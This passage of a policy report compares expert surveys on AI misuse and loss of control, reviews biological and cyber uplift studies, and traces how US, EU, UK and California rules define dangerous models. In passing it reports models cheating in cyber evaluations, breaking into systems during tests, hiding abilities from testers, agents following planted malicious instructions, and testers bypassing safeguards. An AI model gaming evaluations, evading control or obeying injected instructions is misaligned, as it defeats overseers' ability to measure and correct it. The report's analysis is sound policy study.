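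Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their opening discussion that respondents "were clear" that no institution could act on a warning sign of lost control. In the detailed results, the most pointed comments on this come from a smaller group, so the statement is better evidence of a complaint among some informed people than of a consensus.

### Do AI experts disagree?

Other experts also appear to rank misuse first. For the MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert chose three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and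 disinformation and influence (22.1%).

The percentages are lower than IST's partly because the list was long. An even split would have given each risk 12.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks received about twice that. The ranking is more informative than the percentages. AI experts from universities, companies, civil society and government also ranked weapons and cyberattacks highest, with disinformation close behind.

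Probabilities are harder to compare because the surveys asked about different outcomes. The table below includes the MIT study and two other surveys. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has answers from May and June 2026.

| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
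|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI catastrophe kills more than 10 million people | 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | 2050 | Experts' median 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
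| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | Mean 21% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI | 2030 | Mean about 17% |

The 33% and 5% figures do not show that security professionals are six times as worried as AI researchers, because the researchers were considering permanent disempowerment or extinction, while IST's respondents may have included failures that people could survive and perhaps reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute used a threshold of roughly 800 million deaths, eighty times IST's. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it exceeded a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Their experts rated only risks within their own field, which may have raised their estimates.

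The figures in the two rows from the MIT study can be compared with each other, and they are close. Misuse can top a list of concerns even when experts think misaligned AI is nearly as likely to cause a catastrophe.

The ranking of risks can also change with the size of the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure to cause such events, and less often expected the cause to be people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

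### Why rank misuse first and still expect a loss of control?

The two answers do not contradict each other. A ranking shows which danger a person puts ahead of others, and someone who thinks loss of control has a one-in-three chance may think serious misuse is almost certain. There are several possible reasons for the order:

- **Mandate.** IST asked about threats to US national security, and its respondents' careers have mostly been about adversaries. The MIT result suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since experts with other jobs also put weapons and cyberattacks first.
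- **Familiarity.** Security professionals have long experience of hackers and weapons programmes, and little of AI that escapes control. The survey closed before AI companies disclosed, in late July and August, that their models had broken into real systems during tests.
- **Timing.** Criminals can misuse today's AI, while respondents may have associated loss of control with the AGI they expected around 2032.
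- **Question format.** The misuse option combined biological and cyber weapons, so it could attract people who feared either. IST also showed the options in the same order to everyone, which may have favoured those near the top.

Severity may matter as well. Respondents who expected to survive a loss of control could reasonably rank a biological attack above it.

A better survey could separate these explanations. To test the effect of mandate, researchers could ask the same people to rank threats to the United States and threats to humanity, and see whether misuse ranks lower in the second list. To test the effect of format, they could split misuse into separate options, shuffle the order, and ask how likely misuse and loss of control each are to kill the same number of people by the same date. Repeating the survey now would show whether the summer's incidents moved loss of control up the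 ranking. IST could also compare the existing answers of cyber and CBRN specialists with those of diplomats, or answers given before and after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. With 111 respondents, though, only large differences would be detectable.

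## How does the misuse threat model work, and what supports it?

Security professionals and AI experts both rank misuse at or near the top of their concerns. The usual argument is that an AI system could help someone who wants to cause harm by supplying part of the knowledge or skill they lack. The attacker would still face other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, but one who got past them would cause damage, possibly on a very large scale.

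People who work on biological risk often mention Aum Shinrikyo, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In 1995 the Japanese cult released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its members had the intent and some of the skill, and the fear is that AI could give a similar group more of it.

Security analysts often write risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, applies that formula to AI. For misuse, it is convenient to count attacks:

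expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with other available means. In the formula, it is the change in the chance of success. The comparison is essential because a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

### A worked example

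Suppose 100 people or groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average, 0.1 attacks would succeed each year, or one every ten years. If help from AI doubled the chance of success, the average would rise to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. A safeguard that blocked 90% of that help would cut the increase from 0.1 to 0.01. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, the expected deaths would be 100 a year without AI, 200 with unrestricted AI and 110 with the safeguard.

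A safeguard that removes 90% of the help from every attacker achieves the same average reduction as one that removes all of the help from 90 attackers in 100. But if the ten who get around the second safeguard are also the most capable, it prevents less harm than the average implies.

AI could change the other two numbers as well. Some people might try an attack only because AI made it look feasible. If attempts rose to 150 and the chance of success doubled, there would be 0.3 successes a year, three times the original figure. An experiment that measures only how well people perform with AI would miss the extra attempts.

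An attack also consists of steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of making a sound plan and a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out the laboratory work, for an overall chance of 1 in 1,000. An AI system that made every plan perfect would raise the overall chance only to 1 in 100, because 99 in 100 attackers would still fail at the laboratory work. This is why much of the debate about biological weapons concerns how much AI can help someone do that work.

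A more basic limit is that the formula leaves out attacks that no human ordered. If there are no malicious actors, the number of attempts is zero, so the expected harm is zero whatever the AI system can do. An analyst could count these attacks as extra attempts, but checks on users' identities wouldn't reduce them.

### Biological evidence

The first careful studies, from 2024, found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the research organization RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model too. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that if the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 64% of the time). OpenAI ran a larger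 experiment with GPT-4 the same year and found at most a mild improvement. Both organizations judged written answers and used models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

By 2025, models were outscoring specialists on difficult written tests. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, has questions about what to do when virology experiments go wrong. The leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.)

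A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner can extract and apply it. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets with expert scores available. Almost 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

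The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were getting less help than the models could give. But the sample was small, with just ten people doing all the multiple-choice and written tasks, and everyone knew whether they had AI.

The largest test of hands-on work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time without their safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76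 without it (6.6%).

With so few finishers in either group, this is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

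That range makes a very large effect on a single task unlikely, at least for those models. But small gains can multiply across steps. If AI made each of three steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to buy anything suspicious, keep their work secret or combine the tasks into one project.

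### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many people attribute the result to tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them.

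According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 AI users who requested materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). The original count had made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

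The 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. Still, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, because better models can stop recommending the wrong DNA, even if they can't supply manual skill.

Tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than the term suggests. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine skills, which beginners can learn in days to months, from expert judgement, which takes years. It argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the routine skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. The 2025 trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells growing, far more than the researchers expected. Yet about 93% of that group failed to complete the core tasks,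 so either the skills are harder to combine than to learn one at a time, or eight weeks was too short.

### Plans, safeguards and intentions

Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some non-experts planned with a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. But the researchers could confirm a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. An alarming answer from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot makes an attack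 easier unless somebody also checks what people can do without it.

Progress on computer-based work is clearer. Leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the trials by Hong and Zhang and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

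Developers have added safeguards without waiting for proof. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models, partly because its own trials had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift trials often had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now vet people who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. These precautions show that the companies take the danger seriously, but they add little independent evidence of how large it is.

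Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk was still relatively limited, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. He thinks models trained directly on biological data could change this.

Researchers know least about the number of attempts. University of Cambridge researchers found in a July 2026 study that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosives, according to the Irish Times. Anthropic has also blocked users who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, and some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories. These cases show that some dangerous people ask AI for help, but not how many. Trials with novices also reveal little about what a state laboratory would gain, because it already employs experts.

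### Cyber evidence

Models can already carry out long cyberattacks by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it.

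AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy simulation by December 1. The simulated company does sensitive research, and its network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the research systems without being told how, and they did original security research and built their own tools in the process. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

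| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human security team was watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. The network had no cloud services, which most real organizations use, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The test therefore shows what these models can do from a foothold inside an unwatched network, but not how often they would gain that foothold or avoid detection by a good security team.

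The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%, and never succeeded against fully hardened targets.

Progress has been faster than AISI expected. AISI estimates the length of tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The next models exceeded the revised trend too.

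### Why hacking is easier to measure

A computer can check whether a hacker has obtained a particular administrator's credentials, so nobody has to judge how convincing a plan looks. The test is also cheap to repeat. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000, while the laboratory trial took 153 people and eight weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the trial's results in February 2026, developers had replaced the models used in it.

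A simulated network can also run the same software as a real one, and a model can carry out the whole attack on it without hurting anyone. In biology, somebody has to do the physical work, and researchers can ethically test only harmless substitutes for parts of an attack.

A change in the success rate is also hard to detect when successes are rare. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling in the worked example, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. No one will run a trial that large, so biologists measure easier steps and infer the rest.

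Cyber tests have their own problems. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its goal before they count a success. AISI measured the Astra models' capabilities well, but it didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker, so that uplift has to be inferred from the capabilities. A skilled hacker might gain mostly speed, while a beginner might gain a new ability.

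### Do test results predict real attacks?

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization today. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

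The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which broke into systems or disabled services. The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. They have mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that AI tools can find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years.

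The objection is partly right. Zero Energy rewards brilliant research, while the real attacks have so far been simple and fast. Both fit the misuse model. Automation mainly raises the number of attempts, and original research raises the chance that an attempt against a well-defended target succeeds.

There is no similar record for biology, and one successful attack could be a catastrophe. If officials waited for real cases before acting, their best evidence would come too late, so they have to rely on experiments. These may exaggerate the danger, as written tests probably do, or understate it, as a trial with last year's models might.

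### Offence and defence

Defenders can use AI too, and every flaw they repair in time lowers an attacker's chance of success. In a lecture reported in LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said it had drawn up plans for a national defence system that uses AI agents. GCHQ's NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield" in which some agents look for weaknesses and others respond to attacks.

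Which side gains more from AI depends largely on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. If both sides discover a flaw on the same day, and the attacker needs a day to exploit it while the owner needs a month to install the fix, giving both sides the same AI helps the attacker. Haigh advised organizations to fix flaws within hours. Many can't, because they run old equipment that is hard to update or don't know which of their systems are online. A company that monitors its network and fixes flaws quickly could gain an advantage over attackers, while a hospital with twenty-year-old machines might become more vulnerable.

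Automated defence can also do damage. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action in a hospital or factory can be as disruptive as an attack. FAS recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defence. That would give defenders time to use a new model to find and fix flaws before criminals had anything as good.

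The balance looks worse for defenders in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a weapon is also used to create a vaccine or antidote. But a vaccine must pass trials and then be manufactured and distributed, while a contagious disease spreads by itself. For defenders to keep up, AI would have to speed up all of these steps as well as the vaccine's design.

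Governments are investing in defence anyway. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. RAND recommends several layers of protection because no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. For example, three independent barriers that each stop half of all attackers would together stop seven in eight.

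### Open-weight models

Safeguards of the kind in the worked example work best when a company runs the model on its own computers, because it can then refuse requests, suspend users and correct mistakes. Even so, AISI's testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had tested by December 2025. But the time they needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

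An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model that the company Reflection trained to decline dangerous requests, refuses or redirects 88.9% of them. This figure is not comparable to the 90% in the worked example, which is the share of help blocked rather than the share of requests. If each refusal were independent, a person who asked ten times would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one answer. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

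Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data instead. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and found it effective, but users might restore the missing ability by training the models further.

Supporters of safeguards can reply that a delay is still worth having. In the worked example, the safeguard prevents 0.09 successes a year. If an unprotected model of equal ability arrived after six months, the safeguard would have prevented 0.045, plus whatever harm defenders avoided by using the time to prepare. The delay has been getting shorter, however. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

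Uplift also depends on what a new model is compared with. A developer can compare a new open model with those that people can already download and truthfully conclude that it adds little risk. If ten developers do this in turn, the total added risk may grow large even though each release adds only a little. Comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the total, but not which developer was responsible for it.

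Once a capable model is public, protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. In cybersecurity, this means fixing flaws, taking old systems offline and keeping backups. In biology, it could mean stricter checks on companies that make synthetic DNA, which scientists and AI executives called for in an open letter in June 2026. Such checks can stop an attacker regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used.

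## How does a framing become a rule, a threshold or an agency?

Before a government can test or restrict dangerous AI models, officials have to decide which models count as dangerous. A security framing shapes that decision by pointing to a harm, such as hacking. Officials then need a way to measure how well a model could cause that harm. They pick a score above which a model counts as dangerous, and the score determines which models they examine. The harm also affects who examines them. Testing for hacking ability is a natural job for an intelligence agency, and intelligence agencies keep their methods secret.

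### Three American definitions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. In one sentence, the drafters gave two examples of misuse and one of loss of control. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception.

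Officials had no agreed tests for these abilities, so in the meantime they relied on the amount of computation used in training. Developers had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences. They had to disclose how they protected the weights and what their red teams had found. The threshold was crude because it measured size rather than danger, but it covered a very large model whether it was best at hacking, chemistry or deceiving its developers. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, so the security framing also gave the government the power to require these reports.

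In October 2024 Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) added tests. It told the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The memorandum assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codes, and nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department.

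Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and on June 5, 2026 he replaced NSM-25 with a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), the Biden administration had emphasized testing by civilian institutions, while the new memorandum puts more of the checks into national security contracts. On June 2, Trump had signed an order with a third definition of which models are covered.

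### The order of June 2, 2026

One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, prompted the order. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and first gave it to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences. The model gave the administration, which had spent more than a year removing AI rules, a concrete danger to respond to.

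*Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen) reports that the White House withdrew a May draft of the order, which had a 90-day review period, over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies in their competition with China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". The signed order kept the review, which was a response to fear of hackers, but shortened it to 30 days because of the competition with China.

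*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed text in the Federal Register, requires the NSA, the Treasury and the cyber-defence agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting CISA and White House officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they help choose. The public may have to wait more than 30 days, since the period ends with release to those partners.

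This definition omits CBRN weapons and evasion of human control, which were both in the 2023 definition. It would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen or deceive its developers unless the model was also good at hacking.

Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before adversaries exploit them. A cyber-only test suits that purpose, but it is a poor fit for a government that also wants early warning of other dangers.

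### How voluntary is it?

The order includes a clause against any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to every foreign national inside it, because the department feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

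Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval to release the model broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that after Anthropic's experience, no company could regard such a request as voluntary. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

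The order's wording does not rule any of this out. Under the clause, nothing "in this section" authorizes licensing, but all powers under other laws remain intact. The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from adversaries. Because officials had described Mythos as something a rival's army might acquire, they could use compulsory powers they would have lacked if they had called it a faulty product.

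The administration completed the voluntary framework in August and discussed it with companies, but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, outsiders didn't know which models it covers, among other things, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the testing and wants access to "all" AI models, but that its deputy director did not name the companies taking part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products.

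### Laws that name loss of control

Lawmakers in Europe and California chose a wider set of harms. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must by law assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always consider four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include deception, self-replication and a model autonomously creating or improving other AI systems.

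California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed in one of three ways:

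- by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish how they manage these risks. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal-only models to the state.

The thresholds matter as much as the lists. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's rules for systemic risk, but not to SB 53 or Biden's reporting requirement.

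Both laws can include loss of control partly because neither depends on a government test for it. The developer does most of the assessing and has considerable freedom over methods, although the EU's AI Office can examine a model itself. This helps the laws cover more harms, but the public has to rely more on what companies find out about their own products. The American order provides for tests by government experts, but only of one ability.

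### A model that can't hack

Suppose a company trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The model can do the work of a team of AI researchers, including designing experiments and training a better successor, but it is bad at breaking into computers. The company plans to use it internally for several months and then sell access to it in the United States and Europe.

| Regime | Is the model covered? | Who examines it? |
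|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Yes, because of its size | The developer, which reports to the federal government |
| NSM-25 (replaced) | If the developer agrees to testing | The US AI Safety Institute, which would test for automated development of dangerous models |
| Order of June 2, 2026 | No, because it falls below the cyber threshold | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, because of its size | The developer, with possible checks by the AI Office |
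| California's SB 53 | Yes, because of its size | The developer, which sends summaries to the state |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees to testing | The institute |

The June order might first apply to the successor, if the successor turned out to be good at hacking. By then the original model would already have made its contribution. If the company decided to sell neither model, the 30-day period before release would not apply. It would also become less clear whether the EU's AI Act applied, because the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. SB 53 would still require the company to assess the risks of internal use.

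Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noticed these gaps on the day Trump signed the order. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of reactions by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman recommends that the NSA also consider CBRN abilities and the automation of AI research when it designates models. Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to include models that companies never intend to release, because companies often use their most capable models internally long before the public sees them.

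Models that can automate AI research but are poor at hacking may be rare, because AI research is largely programming, and a model that programs very well will probably be good at finding flaws in programs. Ferren doubts that developers can make a model that is incapable of malicious hacking and still sells. If he is right, the cyber threshold will catch most models that can automate research. But a company could remove hacking skills during training, and might have good reasons to do so. Even if the threshold caught the model, the classified benchmark would measure its hacking and not its ability to automate research, which is what made it dangerous.

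### Two institutes with new names

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They gave the institute a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

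AISI continued its research on loss of control, although the announcement gave readers reason to expect less of it. Two months after the announcement, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. That July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, covered self-replication and the possibility that models hide their abilities from testers.

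Resources probably explain part of this. AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI also works closely with the NCSC, and in 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. It still studies loss of control despite its closer ties with intelligence agencies, but its stated focus no longer includes bias.

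The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, announced that the centre would be industry's main point of contact for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation (quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025), yet the centre's evaluations were to be about national security.

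The centre's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changed the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

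The NIST web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. Its evaluators are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is not exhaustive, but the page does not mention loss of control. The centre is also to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The page has no matching instruction for American systems, although a model can behave covertly wherever its developer is based.

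Much of the published work fits this mandate. In 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The centre also counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. The evaluation would help someone choose a model for an office, but not judge whether either country's models would stay under human control. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. Its 600 chemistry questions measure help that could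 serve good or bad ends.

Most of CAISI's work on American models is not public. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) made the broader claim that the centre had stopped publishing research.

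That slightly overstates the case. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in October the centre joined the NSA and CISA in issuing guidance on "control incidents", which NSA (2026) defines as significant real-world actions by AI agents outside the user's intent. Officials were therefore willing to publish general advice and weaknesses in a rival's model while keeping quiet about particular American models.

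The guidance is also evidence that a security agency can work on control failures even when its role in testing models is narrower. It lists ten practices for preparing for, containing and reporting such incidents. But it is advice, and it does not allow the NSA's director to designate a model as covered on the grounds that the model tends to escape restrictions.

### Secret tests and public thresholds

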